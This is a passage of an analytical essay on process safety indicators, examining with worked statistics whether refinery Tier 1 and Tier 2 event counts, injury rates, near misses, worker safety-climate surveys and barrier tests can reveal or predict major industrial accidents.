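For 2024 and 2025 this gives √(90 + 77), or 12.9. The actual difference was 13 events, almost exactly one standard error. If the underlying risk stayed the same, about one pair of years in three would still differ by at least that much, in either direction. For API to be reasonably confident of an improvement, with a 5 per cent risk of mistaking luck for change, the count would have had to fall from 90 to about 65.

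API similarly warns that year-to-year changes "are not typically reliable indicators of underlying performance". In an earlier edition of the figures, it also noted that events come in whole numbers, so "a refinery cannot have 0.2 events in a year". AFPM cautions that comparing single years can lead to premature conclusions. This caution applies to AFPM's own claim of a halving if that claim compares 2011 with 2021.

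Some of the yearly changes are too large to be chance. The drop from 165 events to 106 in 2012 was 3.6 standard errors, and the drop from 147 to 84 in 2016 was 4.1. The 2016 edition of the standard, which moved some fires from Tier 1 to Tier 2, does not easily explain the second drop, because Tier 2 events also fell that year, from 290 to 260. Either the refineries or their reporting changed in 2016, but the totals do not show which.

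The calculation assumes that events are independent. If one cold spell or hurricane causes releases at several refineries, the counts will vary more than the square-root estimate, and chance could explain even more of the yearly changes.

### Judging a single refinery

National totals have the advantage of combining counts from nearly a hundred sites. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's 2012 objection about small numbers applied to "many or possibly most companies" as well as to single sites. The Board also said that the standard entirely failed to address the statistical power of its indicators, meaning the chance that a count will reveal a real change in risk.

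The Board had hired a statistician from RAND, an American research institute, to estimate that power. Gomez reported the results at the Board's hearing. A refinery with 2,000 workers would have one or two Tier 1 events a year, and roughly 80 per cent of American refineries had fewer than 1,000 employees. At many sites, the counts could reliably show an increase in the event rate only if the rate at least doubled.

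The 2025 figures make it possible to work this out again. Seventy-seven events at 92 refineries come to about 0.84 each. If every refinery had exactly that risk, the Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of rare independent events, would give the chance of any particular number:

chance of k events = e^(−m) × m^k ÷ k!

Here m is the expected number of events, 0.84, and e is about 2.718. The probability of no events is e^(−0.84), or 43 per cent. Applied to all 92 refineries, the formula gives the following spread.

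| Tier 1 events in the year | Share of refineries | Number out of 92 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | 40 |
| One | 36% | 33 |
| Two | 15% | 14 |
| Three or more | 5% | 5 |

A league table would put 40 refineries at the top and five at the bottom even if all 92 were equally safe. Real refineries differ in size and hazard, so their actual counts should vary more than this. Even so, a year without Tier 1 events is weak evidence about any one refinery's safety, because a refinery with twice the average risk would still have none in 19 per cent of years.

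Even five years of counts would often fail to reveal that a refinery's risk had doubled. Over that period an average refinery would have 4.2 Tier 1 events, and one whose risk had doubled at the start would have 8.4. If an inspector raised the alarm at nine or more events, an average refinery would reach nine by chance about 3 per cent of the time, which would mean false alarms at two or three refineries across the industry. The refinery with doubled risk would reach nine in only 46 per cent of cases.

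Lowering the alarm threshold to eight events would catch 60 per cent of doublings, but it would more than double the false alarm rate, to 6 per cent. This example also assumes that the inspector knows the normal rate exactly. In practice, the inspector would have to estimate it from the refinery's own past, where events are just as scarce.

Changes in the event rate are even harder to detect at small refineries. At the 2025 rate, a site with 1,000 full-time workers would have a Tier 1 event about once every 21 months. A five-year test with a similar risk of false alarms would detect a doubling of that rate only 35 per cent of the time. Detection also gets harder as the industry improves, because there are fewer events to compare. Gomez's estimate now seems, if anything, to overstate what the counts could detect.

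The standard requires less than the Board wanted. Its guiding principles, as reproduced by GlobalSpec, call for indicators to be statistically valid "at one or more" of the industry, company and facility levels, so an indicator that is valid only for the whole industry meets the standard. Under the principles, validity also requires a consistent definition, a minimum amount of data and a fairly consistent group of reporting companies. The refinery series does not fully meet those conditions even at national level, because its definition has changed twice and the group of refineries has also changed.

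When the U.S. Chemical Safety Board closed its recommendation in 2022, its explanation did not return to the question of statistical power.

### More years, more events or more weight

The simplest remedy is to count for longer. Another is to add Tier 2 events, which were more than twice as numerous as Tier 1 events in 2025. The next table applies both remedies to the average refinery, using 2025 counts. Each alarm is set to keep the false alarm rate at about 3 per cent or less.

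| What the inspector counts | Expected events at normal risk | Expected events at doubled risk | Alarm at | Chance of noticing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 1, one year | 0.8 | 1.7 | 4 | 9% |
| Tier 1, five years | 4.2 | 8.4 | 9 | 46% |
| Tier 1, ten years | 8.4 | 16.7 | 15 | 70% |
| Tiers 1 and 2, one year | 2.8 | 5.6 | 7 | 33% |
| Tiers 1 and 2, five years | 14.1 | 28.2 | 22 | 90% |

Pooling several years of counts delays the detection of a change in risk. A refinery could run at double the normal risk for a decade, and in three cases out of ten the increase would still not be detectable from ten years of Tier 1 counts. By then the refinery may have new managers, new equipment and a new edition of the standard. A rolling average also responds slowly because it pools years. If the true rate doubled and hours stayed the same, a five-year average would be expected to rise by only 20 per cent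 after the first year. Successive averages also share four of their five years, so several similar values in a row are much weaker evidence of stability than they seem.

A company can pool counts from its refineries instead of waiting for more years of data. The 26 companies that reported for 2025 averaged about three Tier 1 events each. At that rate, the average company would have about 15 events in five years, roughly as many as a single refinery has across both tiers. But a company-wide count can hide one bad site, as combined figures did at BP, and pooling doesn't help a company that owns only one refinery.

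In theory, adding Tier 2 events raises the chance of noticing a doubling over five years from 46 to 90 per cent. At the 2012 CSB hearing, Keim said that preliminary data showed significantly more events in Tier 2.

The combined count gives minor events as much weight as explosions. The 90 per cent figure also holds only if both kinds of event double together. If only the Tier 1 risk doubled, the expected combined count would rise from 14.1 to 18.3, and the five-year test would detect the change in only 22 per cent of cases. Counting Tier 1 alone would detect it more often, because the larger number of unchanged Tier 2 events would no longer obscure the increase. Adding Tier 2 therefore helps only to the extent that minor and serious events have the same causes. An inspector could run both tests, but would then get more false alarms.

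Tier 2 counts also depend more on how carefully people report. Keim expected companies to publish them a year later than Tier 1 counts because their systems for recording the smaller events were less mature.

The Board also wanted to count events that fall outside both tiers. Gomez's examples at the hearing included fires at leaks, which crews keep under control with jets of steam. Such events are more numerous, but the smaller the events, the harder it is to agree on what to count. The Board's chairman, Rafael Moure-Eraso, told the same hearing (CSB) that staff at Texas City had found as many as 23,000 near misses a year under one definition and a few hundred under another. When the count depends this much on the definition, a small change in wording could easily affect it more than a real change in risk would.

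**Severity weights** deal with a different weakness, which is that a plain count would miss a shift towards worse events. They make the problem of small numbers worse, though, because a few high scores dominate the total. Suppose that out of 100 Tier 1 events, 80 score 1 point, 15 score 3, four score 9 and one scores 27. The total is 188 points, and a single event supplies 27 of them. The loss of precision depends on how uneven the scores are:

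events needed for each one in a plain count = average of the squared scores ÷ square of the average score

With these invented scores, the result is 12.68 ÷ 1.88², or 3.6, so a weighted total would need 3.6 times as many events to be as steady as a plain count. Seventy-seven weighted events a year would be about as informative as 21 unweighted ones. At a single refinery with one event a year or fewer, the weighted rate would depend mostly on whether that event happened to be severe.

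Keim defended the decision to leave the weights out of the first edition on similar grounds. He told the hearing that their value for such infrequent events was unproven. He compared using them to ranking airline accidents by the number of people on board, and said each accident needs to be examined individually. The weights are now compulsory, but API's public table still gives only unweighted counts and rates. Publishing the number of events in each severity band would show whether the worst ones were becoming more common, without letting a single 27-point event heavily affect the total.

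## Whether injury rates predict process accidents

Injuries are much more frequent than Tier 1 events. In the late 1990s, American sites handling dangerous chemicals averaged about 34 recordable injuries and illnesses a year per 1,000 workers. If injury rates predicted process accidents, the industry would already have had plenty of data for predicting them.

The case for separate process safety indicators assumes that injury rates don't predict process accidents, but some sources state this more strongly than others. *Indicator blues*, from Havtil, the Norwegian regulator that runs RNNP, says that personal safety indicators "have little or no relationship with major accident risk". The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's Texas City report makes the weaker claim that injury rates "do not effectively predict a facility's risk for a catastrophic event" (quoted in Yorio, Haas and colleagues, *Lagging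 or leading?*, 2020). Both claims fit what happened at Texas City, but the weaker one could be true even if the stronger one is false, because injury rates could be related to explosions in general and still predict them poorly.

### Chemical accidents at sites with many injuries

Many safety managers believe the opposite, that a company careful enough to prevent falls will also be careful with its valves and alarms. Elliott, Kleindorfer and colleagues noted in *Linking OII and RMP\*Info Data* (2007) that neither side seemed to have statistics to support its view, and they set out to provide some.

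The researchers combined accident histories from the risk management plans that sites file with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) with injury and illness rates from OSHA's workplace surveys. Both sets of records covered 1996 to 2000. The two agencies did not use a common identification number, so the researchers matched sites by name and address. They could match 1,086 of the 15,219 sites in the EPA's records, which was about a third of the sites that appeared to belong in OSHA's surveys.

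Serious accidents were so rare that the researchers grouped them into two broad kinds. The table compares sites that had at least one such accident with sites that had none.

| Kind of chemical accident | Sites with at least one | Yearly injuries per 100 workers at those sites | Yearly injuries per 100 workers at other sites | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injured someone | 95 | 3.36 | 3.42 | 0.057 |
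| Killed someone, made people evacuate or shelter, harmed the environment, or did at least $100,000 of damage | 53 | 2.62 | 3.46 | 0.039 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if there were no real difference, and researchers usually look for a value below 0.05. Sites with accidents had lower injury rates than sites without them, by 2 per cent in the first row and 24 per cent in the second. Taken at face value, this would mean that a site with a higher injury rate is less likely to have a chemical accident.

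The more likely explanation is that sites do different kinds of work. Poultry plants injure many workers but hold few dangerous chemicals, while petrochemical plants do the reverse. To allow for this, the researchers gave each site a hazard score:

total hazard = sum over all chemicals of log₂(largest quantity on site ÷ EPA threshold)

The EPA sets lower thresholds for more dangerous chemicals. A site with 80,000 pounds of a chemical whose threshold is 10,000 pounds has a hazard score of 3, because 10,000 doubled three times is 80,000. Sites with higher hazard scores tended to have lower injury rates, with a correlation of −0.44.

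The researchers then estimated how the odds of an accident changed with the injury rate among sites with similar hazard scores. They used a form of logistic regression, which in outline is:

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = constant + effect of injury rate + effect of total hazard

Here p is the probability that a site had an accident during the five years. The model let the effect of the injury rate follow a curve instead of a straight line, in case only the worst sites were at higher risk. There was some hint that sites with more than 10 injuries per 100 workers a year, about three times the average, were more likely to have a chemical accident that hurt someone.

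However, neither adjusted result was statistically significant, with p-values of 0.14 for accidents that injured someone and 0.091 for the other kind. The results for injuries were not significant within single industries either, with p-values of 0.13 for 335 food processors and 0.46 for 228 chemical manufacturers. Elliott and colleagues concluded that a low injury rate did not indicate a low accident risk, and that there was only marginal evidence that a high rate indicated a high risk.

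The study was too small to rule out a moderate link. Only 53 sites had an accident of the second kind, so the standard error of the estimated effect is roughly 1 ÷ √(53 × 0.95), or 0.14, for each standard deviation in the injury rate. A study has a good chance of detecting an effect about 2.8 times its standard error. Here, an effect that size would raise the odds of an accident by about half for every 4.7 extra injuries per 100 workers, which is more than the difference between an average site and one with no injuries. The study could easily have missed a weaker effect.

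The data had other weaknesses. OSHA surveyed some sites only once every four years, so a site's injury rate could come from a single year. The analysis also compared injuries and accidents within the same five years, so it did not test whether high injury rates came before accidents. Chemical accidents that hurt workers also add to the injury rate, which should have made injury rates and accidents look more closely related than they are. The researchers still found no strong link, which makes their result somewhat more persuasive.

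### Injury rates and deaths

Other researchers have compared injury rates with deaths, which companies record more consistently than process accidents. *Monitoring major accident risk in offshore oil and gas activities* (Thorsen and Njå, 2014) reports Thorsen's earlier comparison of some of the world's largest oil and gas companies. She found no correlation between their recordable injury rates and their fatal accident rates in 2008 to 2011.

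Their paper covers the comparison in a few sentences and does not give the number of companies, but there are not many oil companies of that size. With ten companies, a correlation would have to reach 0.63 to be statistically significant, and with 20, 0.44. Deaths are also few enough for chance to affect the results a lot. At 1.45 deaths per 100 million hours worked, the 2015 average in IOGP's *Safety in numbers* (2016), a company whose workforce puts in 100 million hours a year would average about six deaths in four years. Chance alone would make the count three or fewer, or nine or more, in roughly three cases out of ten. So Thorsen's result is weak evidence that there is no link.

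Yearly totals for the whole industry have the same problem. The next table uses IOGP's figures for four pairs of years, as reported by IOGP, by SPE's *IOGP Safety Report Shows Reduction in Fatal Accidents*, and by the petroleum engineering magazine JPT in *IOGP releases 2021 safety data* and JPT (2025).

| Years compared | Injury rate | Fatal accident rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 and 2015 | Fell 19% | Rose 41% |
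| 2017 and 2018 | Rose 3% | Fell 8% |
| 2020 and 2021 | Rose 10% | Rose about 36% |
| 2023 and 2024 | Fell 4% | Fell 6% |

The first row uses injuries that kept someone off work, and the others use all recordable injuries. A writer could cite the first row to show that injury rates mislead, or the third to show the opposite. Even the 41 per cent rise is only about 1.7 standard errors if each death is independent of the others. Deaths in the same explosion are not independent, so the true uncertainty is larger.

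### Injuries, near misses and deaths in mines

Mining offers a much larger sample. Yorio and colleagues, who work at the American government's institute for occupational safety research, studied 24,910 American mines from 2006 to 2017. They tested whether a mine's injuries and near misses in one year were associated with a fatal event the next:

log odds of a fatal event this year = constant + b × number of events last year + c × log(hours worked this year)

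They ran the model separately for near misses and for three kinds of injury.

| What the mine reported last year | Change in the odds of a fatal event for each extra report |
|---|---|
| Near miss | 3% higher |
| Injury without lost or restricted days | 4% higher |
| Injury with lost or restricted days | 2% higher |
| Permanently disabling injury | No significant change |

These effects add up, so ten extra near misses would raise a mine's odds of a fatal event by about 34 per cent. But there were 413 fatal events in the 12 years, so fewer than 2 per cent of the mines had one. Even a mine with much higher odds would probably not have one the following year.

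The results for injuries are less stable than those for near misses. Yorio and colleagues compared their results with an earlier study by Yorio and Moore, which used an overlapping group of mines from 2000 to 2012. The earlier study found that permanently disabling injuries were associated with later fatal events, while the two milder kinds of injury were not. The newer study found the reverse. Near misses were significantly associated with later fatal events in both studies.

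Near misses in this study were also more serious than the name suggests. Federal rules require mines to report gas ignitions, roof falls, flooding and hoisting equipment failures even if nobody is hurt. A gas ignition is more like a Tier 1 or Tier 2 event than a minor injury. The firmest finding from the mines is therefore about dangerous events and does little to support using injury rates.

The model adjusted for hours worked but not for the type of mine. Nearly half the mines in the sample produced sand and gravel, and 18 per cent produced coal. If coal mines have more injuries and more deaths than gravel pits of the same size, year after year, the model will link last year's injuries to this year's deaths even if neither reflects how well a particular mine is run. Elliott and colleagues had to correct for a similar difference between industries, although theirs could hide a link rather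 than create one.

Reports of near misses were 67 per cent higher in the year after a fatal event. Yorio and colleagues think a death makes people more willing to report near misses.

### Why explosions are different

A link between injuries and deaths does not establish a link between injuries and explosions, because most people who die at work do not die in explosions. Of the 413 fatal events in the mining study, 392 killed one person. The study also counted the 2010 Upper Big Branch mine disaster, which killed 29, as one event. Oil company deaths have mixed causes as well. In IOGP's 2024 figures, explosions, fires and burns killed 13 of the 32 people who died, a drone strike killed four, and road accidents killed four.

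As with the accident pyramid, injury rates can predict process accidents only to the extent that the two share causes. Bellamy (2015), cited by Yorio and colleagues, examined 23,000 serious incidents and concluded that the frequent, less severe ones provide information about the causes of the severe ones, but only within the same type of hazard. Studying minor falls may therefore help a company prevent fatal falls, but to prevent an explosion it needs to know about leaks, ignitions and failed alarms.

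Even where process accidents cause injuries, the overall injury rate barely reflects a change in their risk. Suppose that Tier 1 events cause 3 per cent of a site's lost-time injuries, as in Concawe's figures for 2024. If the risk of such events doubled and nothing else changed, the site's total would rise by about 3 per cent. At a site with 20 injuries a year, that would add less than one injury on average, while chance alone typically moves the count by four or five.

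Some research finds that fewer injuries go with more deaths. Yorio and colleagues list examples from construction and aviation, and cite Mendeloff and Burns (2013), who found that American states with higher rates of workplace deaths tended to have lower rates of nonfatal injuries. One plausible reason is that injuries are easier to hide than deaths, so a low injury rate can be a sign of poor reporting. A focus on minor injuries may also distract from the major accidents that people really fear, a concern voiced by one of the offshore managers whom Thorsen and Njå interviewed.

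### Deepwater Horizon's good record

Writers on process safety often use Deepwater Horizon to show that a low injury rate does not guarantee safety. Thorsen and Njå group it with Texas City and Esso's Longford plant, as disasters at organisations that had excellent injury records beforehand. The example does show that a low rate is no guarantee, but it is very weak evidence about the relationship between injuries and blowouts.

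One rig is too small for its injury record to mean much. Suppose 120 people are on board at any time and each works 12 hours a day, or about 526,000 hours a year in total. At IOGP's 2015 average of 0.29 lost-time injuries per million hours, the rig would have an 86 per cent chance of going one year without a lost-time injury and a 47 per cent chance of going five. An excellent record may show that a rig is well run, but about half of all average rigs would also go five years without a lost-time injury.

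Good records are also common among rigs that never have a blowout. Suppose 80 of 100 rigs have good injury records, and each has half the blowout risk of a rig with a bad record. The 80 good rigs would still have two-thirds of the blowouts, because there are four times as many of them. We should therefore expect to find many disasters at sites with good records whether or not injury rates help predict disasters. To find out whether they do, researchers need to include the sites that had no disaster, as Elliott and colleagues did.

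### What a low injury rate is worth

This evidence doesn't establish that injury rates have little or no relationship with major accident risk. Elliott and colleagues could have missed a moderate link, and there are good reasons to expect some link, since understaffing and poor supervision can cause both falls and leaks. But injury rates could still be a poor substitute for process safety indicators even if they are linked to major accident risk.

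Suppose the link is real but just weak enough that the study would probably have missed it, with the odds of an accident rising by half for every 4.7 extra injuries per 100 workers. About 5 per cent of the matched sites had an accident of the more serious kind in five years. A site with 4.7 more injuries per 100 workers than average would then have a risk of about 7 per cent. A site with no injuries would still have a risk of nearly 4 per cent, only about one percentage point below the average, so a perfect injury record would not prove that a plant was safe.

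A very high injury rate might still justify a closer look at a plant, since there is some weak evidence of extra risk above 10 injuries per 100 workers, but a low rate is not a good reason to skip an inspection. After Texas City, the Chemical Safety Board advised regulators not to rely on traditional injury data when deciding which plants to inspect.

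## Whether small releases and leading indicators predict major accidents

Supporters of process safety indicators say that injury rates are a poor guide to major accidents, and also that small releases and weakened barriers are a good one. In 2012, for example, Gomez of the Chemical Safety Board described API 754's leading indicators as "likely predictors of serious process failures", according to ISHN.

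"Predict" can refer to three different tasks. Ranking means identifying which of many plants are most likely to have a major accident. Detection means noticing that a plant has become more dangerous than it was. Forecasting means saying that a particular accident is about to happen, such as a certain tower overfilling during its next startup. Ranking is enough for an insurer setting premiums, but a plant manager mostly needs detection, because a comparison with other plants does not show whether the manager's own plant has become more dangerous.

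Forecasting is much harder than the other two. Even if an engineer knew that a plant's chance of a major accident was exactly 2 per cent a year, the best forecast each year would still be "no accident", which would be right 98 per cent of the time but useless.

### When small events reveal the risk of large ones

In a major accident, something goes wrong and then gets worse. Engineers can therefore estimate how often to expect one by adding up the scenarios, which are the separate routes to a disaster:

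major accidents per year = sum over all scenarios of (precursors per year × chance that a precursor escalates)

Suppose an accident at a plant can start with either a leak at a flange (a bolted joint between two pipes) or an overfilled tower. Leaks are common and nearly always harmless, whereas overfills are rare and dangerous. The managers run a campaign to tighten flanges, which halves the leaks, but they neglect the level gauges, and overfills double.

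| | Chance of escalating | Events a year before | Major accidents a year before | Events a year after | Major accidents a year after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flange leaks | 0.0005 | 20 | 0.010 | 10 | 0.005 |
| Tower overfills | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.010 | 0.4 | 0.020 |
| Total | | 20.2 | 0.020 | 10.4 | 0.025 |

The number of events falls by 49 per cent, while the risk of a major accident rises by 25 per cent, from one in 50 years to one in 40.

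A total count reliably tracks changes in risk only if the mix of precursors and their chances of escalating both stay about the same. Suppose the flange campaign never happened, but the plant's gas detectors stopped working and the chance that a leak would escalate doubled to 0.001. The plant would still have 20.2 events a year, but its risk would rise by half, from 0.02 to 0.03.

Counting each scenario separately accounts for the mix but leaves few events to count. In the example, the plant starts with an average of one overfill every five years. After the rate doubles, the expected number is two in five years, but there is a 41 per cent chance of one or none.

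A plant can get around this, as Hopkins advised, by counting an earlier, more common step on the same path, such as a liquid level above its limit. *A literature review on safety performance indicators* (Bellamy and Sol, 2012) describes how BP did this after Texas City. BP built indicators around five concerns, including overpressure, overfilling and corrosion. It counted high-pressure alarms and control loops that were not in their normal setting, for instance because operators had switched them from automatic to manual. BP found more alarms than it expected. Counting earlier steps provides more data, but somebody then has to estimate how often a high level becomes an overfill and how often an overfill becomes an explosion.

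Such estimates are nearly impossible to check against real disasters. A researcher would need about 14,000 plant-years of accident records at each of the two levels of risk to have a good chance of confirming the 25 per cent rise in the example. The 92 refineries in API's figures for 2025 would take about 150 years to supply the records for one level. Nearly all the research therefore uses leaks or other small incidents as the outcome, so even a very good result provides little direct evidence about explosions.

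### Do small and large releases share causes?

Bellamy and Sol wrote their review for RIVM, the Dutch public health and environment institute, because the government wanted indicators its inspectors could use. They found that experts disagreed about whether small incidents predict large ones.

The Energy Institute, a British professional body, argued in 2005 that near misses were not very good predictors of major accidents, and that studying them could divert effort from rarer and more dangerous events. It had examined whether small releases could have become large ones and whether the numbers of each rose and fell together.

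Dutch labour inspectors were more hopeful, based on the incidents they investigated between 2008 and 2010. Many began with small deviations that staff could have corrected, such as an error in process control, a loose connection or equipment not made safe for maintenance. Counting such deviations and finding out why they happen could therefore expose weaknesses before an accident occurs.

These positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different measures. The Energy Institute's criticism applies to counts that mix scenarios, since counting a hundred dripping flanges is little help in judging the risk of an accident at a tower. The Dutch evidence concerns deviations that can lead to a particular kind of accident. Bellamy and Sol similarly concluded that small incidents have to be compared with large ones of the same kind. Bellamy's later study of 23,000 incidents supports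 this.

In more than half the cases in the Dutch investigations, staff had no way to detect the deviation because nothing indicated it. Analyses of European and British accident data found the same thing. The misleading level gauge at Texas City is an extreme example. A plant cannot count deviations that its instruments do not register, so a count of zero is reassuring only if someone has checked the instruments.

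API's national totals allow a crude test of whether Tier 2 events give early warning of Tier 1 events. If they did, the Tier 1 rate would usually move in the same direction as the Tier 2 rate had the year before. Between 2012 and 2025, this happened in 4 of 13 cases, fewer than the six or seven expected by chance.

The test is only weak evidence against Tier 2 as a predictor of Tier 1 events. Chance accounts for many of the yearly changes, and an unusually low rate tends to rise again the next year whatever the underlying risk. Changes at individual refineries could also cancel out in a national total. But these totals provide no evidence that Tier 2 events warn of Tier 1 events.

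### Asking the workforce

Another approach is to survey a plant's workers about safety climate, which is psychologists' term for employees' shared perceptions of how their employer handles safety. A survey can cover matters that Tier 4 indicators also measure, such as overdue work and out-of-date drawings, so it offers an indirect test of leading indicators.

Payne, Bergman and colleagues (2010), in *Leading and lagging*, studied a multinational manufacturer that handled hazardous chemicals. They matched 2007 survey answers from 7,728 employees at 62 sites to the company's incident records for the year before the survey and the year after. Employees rated their agreement with 12 statements on a five-point scale. Some came from the Baker Panel's survey at BP's refineries.

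The company sorted incidents into environmental releases, fires and explosions, and property damage. It also graded them as learning events, near misses or Levels 1 to 3. The table lists every statistically significant correlation between a statement and incidents in the following year. A negative number means sites with better ratings had fewer incidents.

| Statement | Incidents in the following year | Correlation |
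|---|---|---|
| "We do a good job of routine housekeeping at this site" | Level 1 fires and explosions | −0.44 |
| Same statement | Level 2 environmental releases | −0.42 |
| Same statement | Level 1 environmental releases | −0.28 |
| Safety problems are promptly corrected | Level 1 fires and explosions | −0.34 |
| Same statement | Level 2 environmental releases | −0.29 |

A correlation of −0.44 is fairly strong for this kind of research, but housekeeping ratings account for only about 19 per cent of the variation between sites in these fires. Messy sites may well neglect their equipment too, and leaks are easier to spot on a clean floor.

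The results are less impressive given how many correlations the researchers calculated. With 12 statements and 12 combinations of incident type and grade, they had 144 chances to find a link with the following year's incidents. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, chance alone would produce about seven significant results, and they found five. The two strongest are hard to attribute to chance, especially as both concern housekeeping, but the other three may be due to it. The researchers also seem to have used the number of incidents at each site without adjusting for the site's size. If large sites are also untidier, size could explain part of the link with housekeeping.

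Incidents had almost no correlation with ratings of whether managers focused on process safety in audits or of whether operators had the power to shut equipment down. Payne and colleagues point out that most sites scored well on such statements, so the ratings varied little. The result still shows how hard it is to guess which indicators will work, since both statements sound more relevant to explosions than housekeeping does.

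The survey was about as closely related to incidents in the year before as to incidents in the year after. For housekeeping and Level 1 fires, the correlations were −0.40 and −0.44, respectively. The researchers take this as evidence that safety climate is both a lagging and a leading indicator. A simpler possible explanation is that some sites are persistently worse than others and their employees know it. In that case the survey can rank sites, but a manager might rank them just as well from last year's incidents. The study does not show that a fall in a site's score comes before a rise in its incidents.

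The incidents were also small. A Level 1 fire did less than $10,000 of damage, which is less than a tenth of the Tier 1 threshold in API's 2021 edition. The researchers left out Level 3 incidents, such as those with more than $150,000 of property damage, because they were too rare to analyse.

A later study that Payne led with different colleagues did not reproduce the result. *Extending the empirical evidence for process safety climate* (Payne, Véchot and Ashraf, 2023) surveyed 748 employees and contractors in 36 departments of an oil and gas company in the Middle East, most of them in late 2018. The researchers then went through company records from 2009 to 2020 and classified 940 events as process safety events and 275 as personal safety events.

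Process safety climate correlated positively with process safety events in every year, so departments with higher scores tended to have more events. If a good safety climate prevents events, those departments should have had fewer after the survey. The correlation was statistically significant for 2010, 2011 and 2013, long before the survey, but not for 2019 (0.20) or 2020 (0.15). General safety climate did not predict either kind of event.

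The researchers suggest that managers may have responded to the early events by improving safety, which raised the scores years later. I find another explanation at least as likely.

Departments that operate the plant have most of the process events, and they also hold the pre-job safety talks that the survey asked about, while office departments have neither. In a given year, 5 to 13 of the 36 departments had any events, which fits this explanation. The records were also messy, because the company had reorganised its departments and often assigned an event to the department that had to fix the problem. The study is therefore poor evidence that surveys are useless, but it doesn't support the idea that they predict process accidents.

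### Norway's offshore leaks

Norwegian researchers can study a better outcome, because offshore oil and gas leaks are recognised precursors of fires and explosions. The regulator's RNNP programme counts only leaks that start at more than 0.1 kg a second, on the assumption that smaller ones could not cause a major accident. A leak at that rate would release 360 kg in an hour, which is between API's Tier 2 and Tier 1 thresholds for flammable gas released outdoors. Vinnem (2025), in *Risk Level project in Norwegian oil and gas*, thinks the assumption about smaller leaks may need slight revision.

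Three studies compared leaks with surveys of offshore workers:

- Vinnem, Hestad and colleagues (2010), in *Analysis of root causes of major hazard precursors (hydrocarbon leaks)*, used national data and found significant correlations between the number of leaks and safety climate. Earlier attempts with such data had been inconclusive.
- *Safety climate and hydrocarbon leaks* (2011) covers 2,188 respondents and 28 installations of one company. Installations with worse scores had more leaks in the next 12 months, and the scores explained more of the variation than technical indicators did.
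- Aalberg, Kvalheim and colleagues combined 49,500 responses from eight surveys between 2001 and 2015, and found "some support" for safety climate as a predictor of leaks and spills.

Together these studies are the best evidence that a leading indicator can give some information about serious precursors, but that evidence is weaker than the large numbers of respondents suggest. Leaks occur on installations, so the study of 2,188 people is in effect a comparison of 28 platforms. Those platforms' scores also correlated with leaks in the 12 months before the survey, as in the study of 62 manufacturing sites. An old platform with much equipment could have more leaks and a less satisfied crew year after year, and the survey would then rank platforms without detecting any change.

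Norway's national trends offer a rough check on whether worker surveys give early warning of leaks. The country had about 40 leaks a year just after 2000 and six in 2012. Vinnem reports that survey answers about working conditions and safety got worse after 2013. If the surveys gave early warning, leaks should then have risen, but they stayed between five and ten a year and dropped to four in 2023. The worse answers might still have reflected a growing danger that had not yet led to leaks. They might also reflect a change in who replied, because the response rate has gradually fallen and was only 19 per cent in 2023.

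Major accidents are too rare to show whether the fall in leaks made them less likely. *On the analysis of hydrocarbon leaks in the Norwegian offshore industry* (Vinnem, 2010) covers about 175 leaks from 2001 to 2010, a decade with several very serious near misses. Even if none of those leaks had escalated, the true chance of escalation could still be up to about 1.7 per cent per leak. If it were 1 in 500, Norway would have expected only about one major accident from leaks in 12 years even if it had gone on having 40 leaks a year, so a decade without one would be very weak evidence that the fall in leaks had reduced the risk.

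### Tests of barriers

RNNP's test results for safety equipment are closer to API's Tiers 3 and 4 than surveys are. Citing the 2010 study by Vinnem and colleagues, Bellamy and Sol report that barrier performance did not correlate significantly with leaks.

Much of this equipment works only after a leak has started, so this result is weaker evidence against leading indicators than it seems. A fire detector or shutdown valve lowers the chance that a leak escalates but doesn't affect how many leaks occur. In the formula, leak counts give the number of precursors, and these tests give information about escalation. A platform with few leaks and broken detectors could be as dangerous as one with many leaks and good detectors. It is therefore fair to judge pipe inspections by whether they predict leaks, but not fire detector tests.

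A direct test of API's lower tiers would compare Tier 3 and Tier 4 results from many sites with Tier 1 events in later years. Only Tiers 1 and 2 produce standardised rates, as the CSB objected, so researchers would have to combine data from companies that define an overdue inspection or a demand on a safety system differently. They would also need the companies' permission to use internal data, and companies with poor results would have the least reason to give it.

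### What the reviewers concluded

JPT's *Major Accident Indicators in High-Risk Industries* summarises a literature review that Norway's petroleum regulator commissioned, covering 174 documents from 2009 or later. The reviewers found a lack of documented evidence for a link between indicators and major accident risk. They also found a lack of documented evidence that using indicators has an effect, or that particular conditions make indicators more or less reliable.

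Bellamy and Sol started from a list of about 400 articles and reported that scientists had not yet found significant quantitative relationships between indicators and outcomes for major hazards. They quoted Britain's Health and Safety Laboratory, which in 2007 found suggestions that using indicators improves safety but "no concrete evidence of this".

Swuste, van Nunen and colleagues are the most critical. In *Process Safety Indicators, How Solid Is the Concept?* (2019), which draws on their 2016 review, they use the bowtie, a diagram with the causes of an accident on the left, the loss of control in the middle and the consequences on the right. They argue that if leading indicators describe the left side and lagging indicators the right, the two should be connected, but that nobody has demonstrated the connection. They conclude that most published indicators are not "solid" enough.

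Part of their reasoning is that accident theories mostly explain disasters after they happen. A few do suggest things to measure. For example, one list of 11 basic risk factors includes poor design, conflicting goals, inadequate maintenance and poor housekeeping. Poor housekeeping also matches the strongest result in the 2010 survey study.

These three reviews cover overlapping literature, so their conclusions are not independent. They also describe a shortage of tests more than a series of failed ones, and Swuste and colleagues note how little empirical research has been published. The missing connection between leading and lagging indicators is less damaging than they suggest, because a good barrier on the right side of the bowtie can stop most events from escalating. Still, the burden of proof is on those who claim that indicators predict accidents, and they have not met it.

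### What practitioners offer instead

Bellamy and Sol describe a 2011 practitioner analysis by Stough of more than a million records from companies, including ExxonMobil, Shell and Total, in over 100 countries. It linked good safety performance to high rates of near-miss reporting, quick responses and actions completed on time.

That dataset is large, but it mixes process accidents with other kinds of loss, damage and quality problems. A high rate of near-miss reports also counts as a good sign there, but in the American mining study, mines with more near misses had higher odds of a death the following year. Both findings can be true, because a high number can reflect either more near misses or better reporting.

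Scottish Power, an electricity company, used HSE's method and reported fewer process safety incidents, fewer breakdowns and lower costs. Its programme manager said the system drives improvement "just because everyone can see the data". Seeing the data could motivate people to improve even if the indicators predicted nothing. The evidence is also one company's account of its own programme, with no comparison group.

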